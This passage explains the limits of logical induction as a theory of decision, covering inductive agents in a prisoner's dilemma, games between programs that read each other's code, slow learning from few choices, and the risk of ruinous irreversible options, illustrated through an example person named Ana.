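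They also consider two inductive agents who play the same game in every round. In Broome's prisoner's dilemma, with the payoffs divided by ten, the players get 0.5 each if both act nice and 0.1 each if both act nasty. A player who acts nasty while the other acts nice gets 0.7. A player who acts nasty therefore gets at least 0.1, and each agent will average at least this much in the long run if she considers certain very simple hypotheses. For any pattern of play that gives both players more than 0.1, there are two inductive agents who settle as close to it as we like. Two such agents could therefore act nice nearly all the time, although each aims only at her reward in the current round.

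The proof depends on when the agents run their tests. They test the hypothesis "act nasty and get 0.7" only in rounds when both act nasty, so they get 0.1 and the hypothesis's record falls. This requires the two agents to coordinate their random choices. Other pairs of inductive agents settle on acting nasty nearly all the time, so the theorem shows that cooperation is possible but not that it is likely.

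*Math for AI safety* (2026) connects logical induction with games between programs that can read each other's code. Some of these programs cooperate only if they can prove a certain statement about their opponent within a fixed budget, and treat an unfinished proof the same as no proof. A logical inductor could instead assign a probability to "the opponent cooperates" and revise it as the proof search continued. The program would still need a rule for turning that probability into a choice.

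### Few decisions, and no second chance

Ana may choose a new job only a handful of times, and these theorems guarantee nothing about so few choices. An inductive agent could choose badly for the first million rounds and still meet both conditions. When Ana sampled hypotheses about her shop, she could use Hoeffding's inequality to calculate that 738 samples were enough for a given accuracy. These theorems give no such number, and learning can be slow even in simple cases. After 1,000 tests of the bet on π, a hypothesis that promises 0.49 will on average have earned 10 more than it promised, but chance typically moves the total by about 16 in either direction.

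Oesterheld and colleagues think that no theory could tell people in practice what odds to accept on a particular unproven conjecture, so they require only that an agent learn. The computer scientist Stuart Russell and his colleagues instead look for the best program that a given machine can run. Such a program would not need a long run of decisions, but it is usually hard to find, and the designer has to find it.

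An inductive agent also ignores how her present choice affects later ones. Suppose Ana can spend each year working, which is worth 0.6, or studying, which is worth 0.4 but improves every job she is offered afterwards. Under the theory, she would learn to work every year. She could treat a whole career as one option, but then she would have only one round in which to learn.

The need to keep testing is a more serious problem when one failure could ruin Ana. In this theory, every reward lies between 0 and 1 and there is always another round. Suppose a hypothesis recommends putting all her savings into a shop and promises a reward of 1. If its promises keep exceeding her estimates, she has to keep trying it. The first attempt could bankrupt her and leave her with only options worth 0 in every later round. She could still meet both conditions by lowering her estimates to 0, because the conditions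 don't account for the options she has lost.

She could run a market stall for a month before risking her savings. But she would have to judge for herself how much she could learn about running a shop from that. To decide whether the shop was worth the risk, she would still need at least a rough probability and utility for going bankrupt.
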